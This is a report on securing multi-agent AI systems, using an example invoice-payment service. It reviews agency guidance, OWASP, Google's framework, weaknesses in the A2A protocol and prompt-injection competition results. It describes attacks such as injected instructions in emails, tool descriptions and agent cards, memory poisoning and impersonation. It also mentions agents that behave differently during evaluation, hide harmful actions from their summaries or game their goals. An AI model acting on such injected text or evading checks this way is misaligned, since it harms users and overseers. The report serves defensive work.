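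### Tools, data and permissions

The agencies give two examples of agents with too much access: a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Under least privilege, the email agent in the invoice service can read the accounts mailbox but cannot send mail or contact the bank, so an attacker who takes it over can't use it to do either. Least privilege mainly protects against tool misuse. It doesn't stop one agent from manipulating another, although it limits what the attacker gains.

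Short tool lists also reduce ordinary mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues cite benchmarks in which agents with roughly 20 or more tools chose the wrong one up to 50% of the time.

The agencies recommend a central policy check for each action. In one of their scenarios, a customer support agent checks its permissions only at startup. An attacker compromises a scheduling component, uses the agent's old authorisation to reach customer accounts, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies also say that agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and that delegated authority should expire and leave a record of who granted it.

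Short-lived credentials apply the same idea to keys. The payment agent could receive a key that works for only a few minutes, so a stolen copy would soon be useless. OWASP's Top 10 combines such credentials with a policy check before a tool runs. Entro's *Practical Takeaways from the OWASP Securing Agentic Apps Guide*, a vendor's summary of OWASP's earlier guide for builders, adds that keys should be stored securely, replaced regularly and removed when an agent is retired. These measures do not stop a manipulated agent from misusing a key that is still valid.

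Google and OWASP go beyond fixed permissions. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) calls for an agent's permissions to follow its current task, so that an agent helping with creative writing cannot delete files. OWASP uses the term "least agency", which Auth0, a vendor of login software, explains as limiting both what an agent can access and how freely it can act without checking back.

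Least privilege can't take away the payment agent's ability to send money, which the agent needs and the attacker wants to exploit. Designers could still narrow the tool by replacing a function that sends any amount to any account with one that accepts a purchase order number and has ordinary software look up the supplier's account in the register. A false account number in the shared memory would then not be used in a transfer. This protects the choice of account against both tool misuse and manipulation by another agent, though it may not protect other parts of the payment.

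### Identity and authenticated messages

The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. A registry lists the approved agents, and the system refuses access to any agent or key not on it. Agents then connect through mutual TLS. Before exchanging data, each side shows a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key, which an attacker cannot do just by imitating the orchestrator in an email.

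The agencies overstate what mutual TLS provides when they say it also ensures non-repudiation, which means that a sender cannot later deny having sent a message. The two ends of a TLS connection share the keys that protect individual messages, so a saved message does not prove which end wrote it. A digital signature on each message does prove this, because only the sender holds the private key.

However, a copied message still has a valid signature, so an attacker who captured a signed instruction to pay €4,200 could send it again a week later. To prevent such a replay, the sender includes a timestamp and a one-off number in each signed message, and the receiver rejects any message that is too old or repeats a number.

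OWASP's Top 10 also calls for authenticated messages. Authentication addresses inter-agent manipulation by outsiders, who might impersonate an agent or change or replay its messages. But it proves only who sent a message. A compromised agent still has its keys, so its false messages pass authentication. The receiver can detect false content only by checking it against something the sender does not control.

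### Signed agent cards in the Agent2Agent protocol

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), released by Google in April 2025, standardises how agents from different organisations find one another and hand over tasks. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file that gives its name, description, skills, address and login methods. If the orchestrator of the invoice service needs an outside agent to check tax numbers, it downloads the cards of several candidates, and its model picks one based on their descriptions.

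*Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025) warns that an attacker can publish a forged agent card to impersonate a trusted agent and receive its tasks. *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) recommends that publishers sign their cards so that clients can detect forgeries and changes. However, *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) points out that both signing and authentication are optional in A2A.

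Making the optional safeguards compulsory would not be enough. In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) analysed version 1.0.0 of the protocol, assuming that everyone follows every rule and uses every optional safeguard. They converted the specification into a model with 37 states and 76 transitions, then used LLMs to search it for possible attacks. Expert review confirmed 11 of the 15 distinct candidate attacks. The table shows the three that the researchers examined most closely.

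| Weakness | What an authenticated agent can do | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody verifies skill claims | Advertise a skill it lacks, receive confidential data and return invented results | A trusted third party signs the claim |
| Conversations have no owner | Join another client's conversation if it knows the identifier, get answers based on that client's data and influence later ones | The server ties each conversation to the client that started it |
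| Identity disappears along a chain of agents | Pass a request for credentials back to the user, then keep and reuse the credentials | A signed token names the original user and each agent in the chain; credentials work only for their intended holder |

For each of the three weaknesses, Lotfi and colleagues built a formal model and checked it with software. In the model, A2A's existing protections allowed the attack, which became impossible once they added the fix. This is good evidence of gaps in the specification, but it doesn't show that a particular product is vulnerable, since developers may have added their own checks. All three weaknesses allow inter-agent manipulation, and stolen credentials can also lead to tool misuse.

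Misleading cards already exist. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues searched 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards. Two reviewers judged 282 of them harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card contained the claim that its agent "should be the top recommendation" for certain tasks. A signature would have made no difference, because it can only confirm that the provider wrote the card.

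The team also tested LLMs as judges that read a card before the orchestrator does. The judge has no tools or memory, so an instruction that fools it cannot make it act. On the 310 real cards, GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious ones and wrongly flagged 14 harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged 129 harmless cards, which would make automatic selection impractical. When the team planted attacks in real cards, the best judge caught 97.0% of them and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the untouched cards. On a set of entirely artificial cards, the detection rates of nine judges ranged from 25.8% to 92.3%.

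A company with an invoice service probably needs only a few outside agents, so a fixed list of approved ones is simpler than screening every agent's card. The list would not help if an attacker took over an approved provider's website and replaced the agent's card.

### Human approval and separate roles

The agencies recommend several kinds of human control: live monitoring with a way to interrupt the system, mandatory approval of decisions, and audits with a way to reverse actions. The right choice depends largely on whether staff can undo the action. They can restore an altered note in shared memory but may never recover a bank transfer, so approval has to come before payment. Díaz and colleagues also call for explicit confirmation of critical or irreversible actions, including significant financial transactions.

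The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Approval by several agents adds little protection if they all rely on the same source. A person who sees only "Pay invoice, €4,200" is no better able to notice fraud, so the approval screen should also show the account number, its source and whether the company has paid that account before.

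If staff have time to read that information, an approval step can stop both tool misuse and the results of manipulation between agents. More approvals are not necessarily safer. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a five-agent workflow can turn one operation into five requests, which people start approving without looking. A single approval immediately before the transfer would suit the invoice service better.

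The agencies also want designers to separate roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". The invoice service already separates reading from paying. Separating roles limits tool misuse, though a reader can still pass false information to an actuator. Explicit control flows fix the permitted order of steps, so a message cannot insert a new one. The agencies would also deny isolated agents write access to the logs, which prevents a compromised agent from deleting the evidence.

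The agencies recommend a clear instruction hierarchy in the prompt, which tells the model whose instructions take priority when they conflict. The hierarchy is meant to counter both threats and can make an attack less likely to succeed, but it is weaker than separation outside the model because only outside software can enforce the boundary between instructions and data.

### ATFAA-SHIELD's six strategies

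*Securing Agentic AI* (Narajala and Narayan, 2025) combines many of these controls into one framework, with a list of threats called ATFAA and a set of strategies against them called SHIELD. The last column of the table relates each strategy to the two threats discussed here.

| Strategy | How it works | Tool misuse or inter-agent manipulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Network rules and gateways restrict which components and tools each agent can reach | Both; it limits how far an attack spreads |
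| Heuristic monitoring | Software learns an agent's normal behaviour and flags departures from it | Both, if the attack looks unusual |
| Integrity verification | Cryptographic checks reveal changes to code, models or stored data | Manipulation through tampering or a false identity |
| Escalation control | Software checks the context of sensitive actions and grants extra permissions only for as long as needed | Mainly tool misuse |
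| Logging immutability | Tamper-resistant logs record decisions, tool calls and messages | Prevents neither, but helps investigators trace both |
| Decentralized oversight | Several independent people or systems must approve critical actions | Both, if the approvers use independent sources |

The framework addresses memory poisoning with integrity verification, which is only a partial solution. A cryptographic check can detect changes made to an entry after an agent stored it. But if a forged invoice leads the email agent to store a false account number, the entry passes the check because nobody has altered it.

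Narajala and Narayan acknowledge that SHIELD's controls have drawbacks. Monitoring can slow a system down and needs careful tuning to avoid false alarms. Tamper-resistant logs can be expensive, repeated permission checks can annoy users, and strict segmentation is hard to maintain when agents need flexible access. They describe the work as mainly theoretical. Seven security researchers and AI practitioners reviewed it, but it was not tested with extensive attacks on live systems. SHIELD is a reasonable checklist, but there is little evidence of how much protection it provides.

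### Google's two layers

Google's approach combines fixed rules outside the model with defences that use models. A policy engine, which is ordinary software, intercepts each tool call and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Díaz and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent whose engine blocks purchases over $500 and requires confirmation for those between $100 and $500. Another rule might stop an agent from emailing outsiders after it has read data from a suspicious source.

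Such an engine applies its rules regardless of the wording of an email, which makes it a strong control on tool misuse. It also limits inter-agent manipulation, but only when the manipulated agent attempts something a rule forbids.

A sample refund agent from Google combines this with other controls. In the attack in Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust*, a customer with a $149 order tells the agent to refund $10,000 and run code that exposes secret keys. A gateway between the agent and the database enforces a transaction limit and blocks the refund. Generated code runs in an isolated environment without network access and stops after five seconds. The agent also signs every change it makes to the database, so a later audit can detect tampering. Signing alone would not stop the fraud, because a deceived agent would sign the $10,000 refund too.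 This is a demonstration, and Help Net Security reports no success rates.

To stop a €4,200 payment to the wrong account, the invoice service's policy engine would have to compare the account number with the supplier register, because an amount limit would not catch the error. Writing such rules takes knowledge of the business, and Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that fixed rules scale poorly and often miss the context. For example, sending an email after reading a document may be what the user asked for, or it may be data theft.

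The model-based defences are meant to fill that gap. Developers train the main model on examples of attacks, use smaller "guard models" to look for suspicious inputs and outputs, and have models predict whether a plan will cause harm. These defences can address both threats and may recognise attacks that the rules don't cover. But new attacks can get past them, so Google does not rely on them alone for critical actions. The abstract on Google's research site (Díaz and Olive, 2025) describes the whole framework as "aspirational", so Google's agents may not all work this way yet.

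The software developer Simon Willison criticised Google's paper for being less strict than an earlier one on design patterns for agents. Under the earlier paper's rule, once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. Google's approach allows more exceptions and depends more on judging the risk of each action.

### Evidence on information-flow control

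Information-flow control comes closer to the stricter rule. Software labels data by its source or secrecy, keeps the label attached as agents copy or summarise the data, and checks that label before a tool call. If an account number passes from an email through the shared memory to the payment agent, it keeps its "untrusted" label, and the system can refuse the transfer. The method can address both tool misuse and inter-agent manipulation. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of multi-agent security, it works best when all the relevant data passes through the control and the labels remain trustworthy.

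Someone has to assign the labels first. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) tested a system called FIDES on the AgentDojo benchmark, which has no explicit labels, so the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks targeted it. That rule is clear, but a company does not know in advance where an attack will arrive. It would have to distrust more of its data, which could block more legitimate work.

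Three tests from 2026 give an idea of the benefits and costs. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the cost of combining CaMeL, the defence that separates planning from reading untrusted data, with their separate channels for instructions and data between agents. *SPA* (2026) tested information-flow control on an agent that makes its plan first. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) enforced two policies against an attempt to steal data by email and compared them with a prompt telling the agent not to leak data.

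| Test | Attack success without enforcement | Attack success with enforcement | Effect on legitimate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, average of five models | 12.9% | 0.0% | Completion fell by 24.8 percentage points on a separate set of 112 tasks |
| *SPA* | 0.4% | 0.0% | Completion fell from 53.0% to 29.0% |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | All completed |

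The drawbacks in the first two rows are large. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, using CaMeL on each agent caused most of the loss, lowering completion by 21.6 points. The separate channels lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, CaMeL lowered completion by 13.4 points and the channels by only 0.85 more. The defence therefore reduces completion less with better models. It may also be less necessary for them, although adaptive attacks in large-scale tests have had some success against every frontier model included.

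Many of the failures occurred because a CaMeL agent follows a fixed plan and cannot add a step when a result requires one. Some agents also received data for a different machine or date range than they had requested, and continued their fixed plan with that data. A similar agent in the invoice service might find two purchase orders for one invoice and have no planned step for asking which is right.

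The trade-off looks worst in *SPA*. Enforcement prevented four successful attacks, all in banking tasks, across 949 runs, and lowered task completion by 24 percentage points. The baseline agent was already hard to attack, so enforcement could add little security. With enforcement on, the information-flow check stopped about 53% of trials, usually because the plan used untrusted data in a call to a more trusted tool.

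The third test is encouraging but very small. Even if its five trials were independent, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate as high as about 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. One of the test's policies is Bell–LaPadula, a classic rule that stops secret information from flowing to less secret places. It would not stop a payment to a false account, because the account number is untrustworthy, not secret.

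*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that some AgentDojo attacks overwrite information the task needs, such as the contents of a bill the agent has to pay. The agent then cannot complete the task whatever defence it uses, so completion rates measured during attacks may make a defence look worse than it is. This flaw does not explain the losses that Peters-Gill and colleagues report, because those occurred on tasks without attacks.

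Their security guarantee covers only systems in which each agent takes instructions from a single parent, and they leave shared memory to future work. The invoice service as designed has a shared memory, so the guarantee does not apply to it. The current software can also miss indirect influence, such as when untrusted data determines which of two trusted values an agent uses.

In the invoice service, a strict information-flow rule would block genuine invoices as well as forged ones, because the account number in both comes from an email. A payment tool avoids this if it accepts only a purchase order number and also takes the amount from the order. The email then only identifies which order to pay. An attacker could still cause an early or duplicate payment, but the money would go to a real supplier.

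## Development: what the guidance asks for

Even a payment tool that accepts only a purchase order number runs on software, data and a language model that mostly come from outside the company. During development, the company has to vet those parts, control what the agents may store, and test the whole system before connecting it to the real bank account.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners cover development in a chapter mainly for developers and vendors. NSA's older *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK, covers data in more depth, but it deals with AI systems in general and has no separate advice for agents.

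| Task | Six agencies, 2026 | NSA and partners, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Vet models | Trusted sources and current versions | Assurances from the model's developer about its training data |
| Vet tools and outside agents | A registry of trusted components; an approved list of tools and versions | Outside its scope |
| Protect data | Input checks and prompt injection filters | Hashes, signatures and a record of where data came from |
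| Check memory writes | Only general input checks | Only general rules on data integrity |
| Test | Isolated test environments, red teaming and simulations with several agents | Adversarial testing of models; new checks when data changes |

The CDAO toolkit puts much of this work in its stage 4. CDAO intends developers, purchasing teams, lawyers and end users to carry out the assessments together, which suits a company that buys its system. CDAO updates the toolkit continuously, so anyone who scores it should keep a dated copy.

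OWASP's guide for builders is now in its second version. OWASP presented the *Securing Agentic Applications Guide 1.0* (2025) as concrete technical advice on designing, developing and deploying agents. Its description of the November 2026 version adds securing agents to that list and names supply chain security, runtime protection and assurance testing among the topics. The launch statement for the first version, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, already referred to multi-agent architectures, so that coverage is not new. OWASP's announcement doesn't list the revisions, so a company that scored the first version should score the second from scratch rather than assume that OWASP has closed the old gaps.

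### Component lists, signatures and fixed versions

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a product's components, with their versions and suppliers. The six agencies refer buyers of agentic systems to CISA's advice on SBOMs, and OWASP (2026) offers a free tool that generates them for AI systems. An AI system's SBOM should cover third-party models, training data and adapters (add-ons that change a model's behaviour) as well as code, because these are also part of the supply chain, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

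The list is most useful when a component turns out to be compromised. In March 2026, a backdoored version of the LiteLLM package was available for three hours on PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Dozens of agent frameworks use LiteLLM to connect to language models, and Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports nearly 47,000 downloads in that time. An SBOM would have let a company quickly check whether its invoice service contained the bad version, but it would not have stopped the download.

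Version pinning might have protected companies from the LiteLLM backdoor. Developers record the exact version of a package they want, and the installer uses only that version until somebody changes the record. A company that had pinned an earlier version of LiteLLM would not have received the backdoor through an automatic update.

A signed manifest protects a chosen version of a package from tampering. It lists each file with its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, and the publisher signs the list. The installer recomputes the hashes, and a mismatch shows that a file has changed since the publisher signed.

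These safeguards offer little protection against a dishonest publisher. The package postmark-mcp, which gave agents a tool through MCP, had fifteen clean versions before the next one added a single line that sent data out. A signature on that version would have been genuine, and pinning would have protected developers only until they upgraded.

Pinned components also keep the known flaws of their old versions. The agencies want components kept up to date and approved tool versions verified regularly, but both are hard to do when software changes quickly. Help Net Security reports that seven of the 53 agent projects OWASP tracks release updates at least daily, and one averaged a release every eight hours. A reasonable compromise is to install security fixes after a short set of attack tests and leave other updates for a scheduled review.

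Lists of approved commands can fail too if they check only a command's name. A flaw in the coding tool Cursor let an attacker alter the agent's working environment so that permitted commands ran malicious code. The list made the attack easier because Cursor approved those commands automatically.

OWASP expects these records fairly late in the development of a company's AI governance. Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework* (2026) describes four levels of governance, from 0 to 3, and companies establish AI bills of materials and version records at Level 2. That level also requires human involvement in high-impact decisions, so the basic invoice service would not reach it even with a perfect SBOM.

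### A signed tool with a misleading description

Suppose the company connects the currency converter from the earlier example, and the converter's description falsely states that foreign-currency payments must go through a clearing account, then gives the attacker's account number. The publisher wrote and signed this text.

| Safeguard | What it confirms | What happens with the converter |
|---|---|---|
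| SBOM | Which converter and version the system contains | The list is correct |
| Signed manifest | The files are the ones the publisher signed | The signature is valid |
| Version pinning | The version is the one the developers chose | The false description stays in place |
| Approved tool list | Somebody has accepted the tool | The agent may use it |

The agencies come closest to addressing this problem when they recommend a standard format for tool descriptions, without persuasive language. They recommend this because agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. The rule would remove a line such as "always use this converter first", but the sentence about the clearing account is neutral in tone and could easily remain.

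Developers would do better to write the description themselves and limit it to what the tool does and which values it needs. They can then run the same test payments with and without the converter. The converter shouldn't affect the account number, so any difference in that number is a failure. The agencies ask developers to verify that agents use tools in line with security policy, but they don't specify a test like this one.

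If the converter runs on its provider's server, the company cannot pin the code. The agencies warn that a tool can send arbitrary instructions back to the model, so the company should treat the tool's replies as untrusted input.

The same applies to agents from outside suppliers. The agencies' registry of trusted components helps against "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a tool or agent under a name similar to that of a real one, but it can't show that a correctly named agent gives honest answers. Developers can test an agent with questions they know the answers to, but the postmark-mcp case shows why good behaviour during a trial is weak evidence about later versions.

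### Models, training data and retrieval data

A company that rents a model usually can't inspect the data it was trained on. NSA and its partners suggest that such a company consider requiring the provider to certify formally that the model is free from known compromised data. A provider could honestly certify this even if the model had been trained on poisoned data that the provider hadn't found. The agencies also admit that they cannot yet prescribe precise methods for filtering the training data of large general-purpose models.

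Much of the advice in the 2026 chapter similarly requires control over training. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend training agents in simulated environments, with examples of attacks. They also want developers to test for specification gaming, in which an agent meets the wording of its goal but defeats the purpose, for example by blocking security updates to keep a server running. The owner of an invoice service built on a rented model can only ask the vendor about this work. A scorer should note who can follow each recommendation, because a document may score well on measures that its reader cannot carry out.

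The company has more control over retrieval data, the documents a system looks up while running and adds to the model's prompt. NSA and its partners mostly discuss training data, but two of the attacks they describe also threaten a retrieval collection built from web pages.

Split-view poisoning targets datasets that store links to pages. The attacker buys an expired web domain that some of the links point to. The agencies estimate that buying enough of a dataset to poison it often costs about $1,000, and in one case $60. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a public site shortly before someone makes a scheduled copy of it. The agencies cite an analysis that found attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

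A hash recorded when the company approved a page will reveal a later replacement, but not a malicious edit made before approval. For sites that anyone can edit, the agencies recommend delaying new edits until someone reviews them, or copying pages in a random order so that attackers cannot time their edits. They concede that reviewers may still miss subtle changes.

Developers also need to test the separation between customers. According to SC Media, weaknesses in a retrieval database can let one customer infer what another's documents contain, even if everyone has to log in. If a vendor runs the invoice service for several companies, its developers should try to extract one company's purchase orders through another's records agent.

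### What agents may write to memory

The development chapter of the 2026 guide recommends checking all inputs to agents but recommends nothing specific to memory writes. A filter on incoming email is not a substitute, since it would miss a forged invoice. OWASP's taxonomy recommends checking content before it is written to memory and having a way to restore the memory's earlier contents.

NSA and its partners offer useful additions, although they had datasets in mind. They advise checking data before storing it, keeping suspicious data out, signing each revision and saving changes as new entries. In the invoice service, a write to the shared memory could work like this:

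1. The email agent fills in a form with the supplier, order number, amount and account number. The form has no field for free text, which leaves little room for a hidden instruction.
2. Ordinary software adds the agent's identity, the time and a link to the original email. The model cannot edit these labels.
3. The software compares the account number with the supplier register. If the two differ, it holds the entry where the payment agent cannot read it. An employee then calls the supplier, using the phone number in the register and not the one on the invoice.
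4. The software saves an accepted entry as a new version and keeps the old one.

The third step gives the most protection against fraud. The labels show only where an entry came from, not whether it is true. NSA and its partners say the same about content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits. The labels would still help staff find every payment that relied on a false entry.

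The check is weak for new suppliers because the register has no account number for them yet. Somebody has to verify the first number independently. Otherwise, an attacker could supply it, and the check would compare later invoices with the attacker's number.

Summaries need links to the entries they are based on, so that staff can remove everything derived from a false entry. If old versions are kept, an agent may find a rejected account number and use it again. Agents should therefore see only current entries, while investigators should have access to the full history.

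NSA and its partners want developers to verify and validate a model again each time new data or user feedback goes into it. An agent's memory may change hundreds of times a day, so a full round of testing after each change is impractical. Checking every write to memory is a more realistic way to apply the same principle. Developers should measure how many false entries the check stops and how many genuine ones it delays.

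### Testing one agent and testing the system

Every agent in the invoice service could pass its own tests while the service pays a criminal. Given a forged invoice, the email agent passes if it copies the details correctly, the records agent if it finds the purchase order, and the payment agent if it pays the account it was given. To see the failure, testers have to follow the invoice from the mailbox to a simulated bank and check the account number that was paid against the register.

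| | Test of one agent | Test of the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | Something the agent reads | Any way into the system, or one of its agents |
| What counts as a failure | A harmful action by that agent | Harm anywhere, even if each agent did its own job |
| What runs | One agent, with fixed replies standing in for the others | All the agents, tools and memory together |
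| How long it lasts | Often one task | Several tasks, so that a false note on Monday can affect a payment on Friday |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners come closest to asking for system tests. They want evaluations with and without other agents present, at different levels of autonomy and with different tools. They also recommend simulations "such as multi-agent red teaming or chaos testing". Chaos testing means making parts of a system fail on purpose. Both methods are only examples, so a company could follow the advice with some other simulation. The guide doesn't specify a number of runs or a pass mark.

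The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, and suggest varying its timing to make tests more realistic. They recommend sampling several responses to the same prompt to show the full range of an agent's behaviour. This helps in security testing, where the most harmful response matters most.

The data sheet from NSA and its partners calls for adversarial testing of models, which is narrower than testing a system of agents. CDAO's stage 4 includes security tests, and OWASP lists assurance testing as a topic in its new guide. OWASP also provides criteria for choosing a red-teaming vendor.

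### What attack tests have found

In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) showed how misleading a fixed set of attacks can be. CAISI tested agents running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, which simulates office work, travel booking, Slack and banking. An attack succeeded if text in the agent's data made it complete a malicious task.

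The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. The researchers then worked with testers from the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks using a random selection of the office tasks, and tried them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in the other three environments, so they did not depend on details of the office tasks.

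Both measurements used the same model, so a vendor could have truthfully advertised the 11% even though a few skilled people could reach 81%. These figures are weak evidence about today's models, but the problem with testing against only old attacks remains.

CAISI also tried five malicious tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attack had an independent 57% chance on each attempt, nearly all would have succeeded at least once in 25 tries. The smaller rise suggests that some combinations of attack and task are much harder than others. The average doesn't show this variation, and a harmless email counts as much in it as the theft of a user's files.

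*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a much larger test on newer models, a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, including office tools, coding and computer use. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action without mentioning it in its final answer. In one scenario, the agent marks an email about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary.

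Participants broke every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates count every attempt, including those that participants never submitted for judging. Overall, about 3.2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8% of submissions. Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so participants had not run out of working attacks by the end.

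The attackers had the advantage of seeing the conversation so far and knowing exactly which action to aim for, but they had only one turn and could not adapt to the agent's response within an attack. Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

Low success rates still matter if attackers can keep trying. At 0.5%, an attacker would succeed about once in 200 attempts on average, and sending 200 emails costs almost nothing. *AgentCanary* (2026), a set of agent tests in working software environments, likewise identifies persistence and scale as the main danger of hidden instructions. It also found that instructions blended into ordinary task text are harder to notice but often weaker.

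Attacks also carry over from one model to another. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that succeeded against more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, while the reverse did not hold. Developers who switch to a cheaper model should therefore test it with attacks that worked on more robust models.

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. The scenarios now include unintended financial transactions. A separate three-week bug bounty targets production agents, including the software around the model, so it tests something closer to what companies release.

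Neither CAISI's 2025 tests nor the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed involved attacks on a team of cooperating agents, so their success rates can't be applied directly to the invoice service. Its developers have to measure their own rates, which takes many runs. If a forged invoice causes no false payments in 25 independent runs, the true rate of false payments could still be as high as about 11%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a false payment, and the result applies only to that kind of forgery.

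## Deployment and operation: what the guidance asks for

Once the invoice service has passed its tests, the company can release it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners address their advice on deployment and operation mainly to vendors and operators, so a company that bought its service ready-made can follow much of that advice itself.

An older sheet from NSA and partner agencies, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024), covers AI systems in general. According to Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems*, its goals include better confidentiality, integrity and availability. These traditional aims of computer security only partly fit the misuse of a valid permission. When the payment agent sends €4,200 to a criminal, the service stays available and the bank credential stays secret, but integrity fails because the system accepted a false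 account number as genuine.

### Staged rollout

The six agencies recommend increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases. At first, a sandbox (an isolated environment) or a restricted interface limits what the agent can do. The operator then uses continuous evaluation to decide when to extend the agent's access and when to withdraw it after failures. The UK NCSC's shorter advice, covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, is to begin with tightly bounded pilots on clearly defined tasks.

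The joint guide sets no number of stages, minimum duration or pass mark, so a company has to choose its own. For the invoice service, the stages could look like this:

| Stage | What the service may do | Reason to go back a stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft payments, which staff compare with the ones they make themselves | None |
| 2 | Pay registered suppliers up to €500, with a person approving each payment | A wrong account number reaches the approver |
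| 3 | Pay registered suppliers up to €500 without approval, and larger sums with it | Any wrong payment, or a failure of the monitoring |

Stage 1 is the low-risk version because the service needs no bank credential. In stage 3, the company can calculate how much it could lose to payments that nobody approves. If the service makes up to 20 such payments a day and staff read the list each evening, an attacker could take €10,000 before anyone looks. A daily limit of €2,000 at the bank for these payments would cap the loss at that amount, whatever the agents do.

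The agencies present their restriction to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks as lasting only until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. On a strict reading, the invoice service should stay in stage 1 for now.

The UK NCSC also wants organisations to decide before deployment who owns the system, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. For the invoice service, the person who can stop it must be reachable whenever payments can go out, including Friday evenings.

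### Isolation and safe defaults

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend putting high-risk agents in separate domains, so the payment agent could run on a network segment that reaches only the bank and the supplier register. But the invoice service also has a shared memory, through which a false account number can cross between segments. The company therefore has to isolate data too, which is the purpose of holding back unconfirmed memory entries.

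Two of the agencies' recommendations on defaults can conflict. They recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, but also that systems degrade gracefully, keeping some functions when others fail. If the records agent stopped working, a service built to keep going might skip the purchase order check and pay anyway. The company should therefore specify which functions may continue. For example, the service could keep reading invoices and drafting payments but stop making transfers.

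An agent's uncertainty is a poor trigger for stopping, because a well-made forgery gives the email agent no reason to doubt what it reads. Ordinary software can instead stop a payment when the account is new, the purchase order is missing or the monitoring has failed.

### Controls in the harness

In 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) released separate guidance on the harness, the software around a model that runs its tools and applies its permissions. In ASD's view, the harness affects the security, governance and operational risk of agentic systems. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reports that the agency urges controls at the harness level.

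If nobody can make a model reliably ignore hidden instructions, the software that carries out its requests is an obvious place for a firm limit. In the invoice service, a payment could pass through the harness like this:

1. The payment agent's model writes a request to use the transfer tool for a certain purchase order.
2. The harness checks that this agent may use the tool, that the order exists and is unpaid, and that the amount is within the limit.
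3. The harness adds the bank credential, which the model never sees, and sends the transfer.
4. The harness logs the request and the result, then returns the result to the model as text.

At step 2, the harness acts as a policy engine like Google's. It also controls which memory entries enter a prompt and how one agent's output reaches another. The separate instruction and data channels that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested would belong at this step.

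The six agencies' joint guide mixes harness controls with instructions to the model. Deny lists, safety policies at the interface to a tool and constraints that agents cannot override belong in the harness. The guide also recommends explicit "do-not-do" rules, which would be much weaker if they were only written in a prompt. A scorer should record whether a document recommends rules enforced by the harness or rules written in a prompt. The agencies also suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy, which relies on a model.

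Moving controls into the harness concentrates risk there, because one flaw can affect every agent that runs on it. A buyer should ask the vendor who can change each setting and whether any agent can edit the harness's configuration.

### Logs that connect several agents

The agencies recommend monitoring everything an agent does, including prompts, tool calls, memory use, reasoning and decisions. They show why this is difficult with an example of agents that jointly approve payments. Each agent makes a small part of the decision and the logs are fragmented, so investigators struggle to find which part caused an error. Complete logs are also hard to use, because long chains of reasoning produce huge, repetitive files.

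An attack on the invoice service could leave these entries, none of which is suspicious by itself:

| Time | Agent | Log entry |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:10 | Email agent | Saved a new account number for a known supplier |
| Monday, 09:12 | Records agent | Found a matching purchase order |
| Friday, 14:00 | Orchestrator | Requested payment of another, genuine invoice |
| Friday, 14:01 | Payment agent | Paid €4,200, within its limit |

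The agencies recommend a unified audit log of all exchanges between agents, though in the development chapter. Somebody who reads the log entries together can see that the account number came only from an email and that nobody confirmed it. An invoice number on every entry would not be enough, because the false account number arrived with one invoice and affected another. The log also has to record which version of which memory entry the payment agent read.

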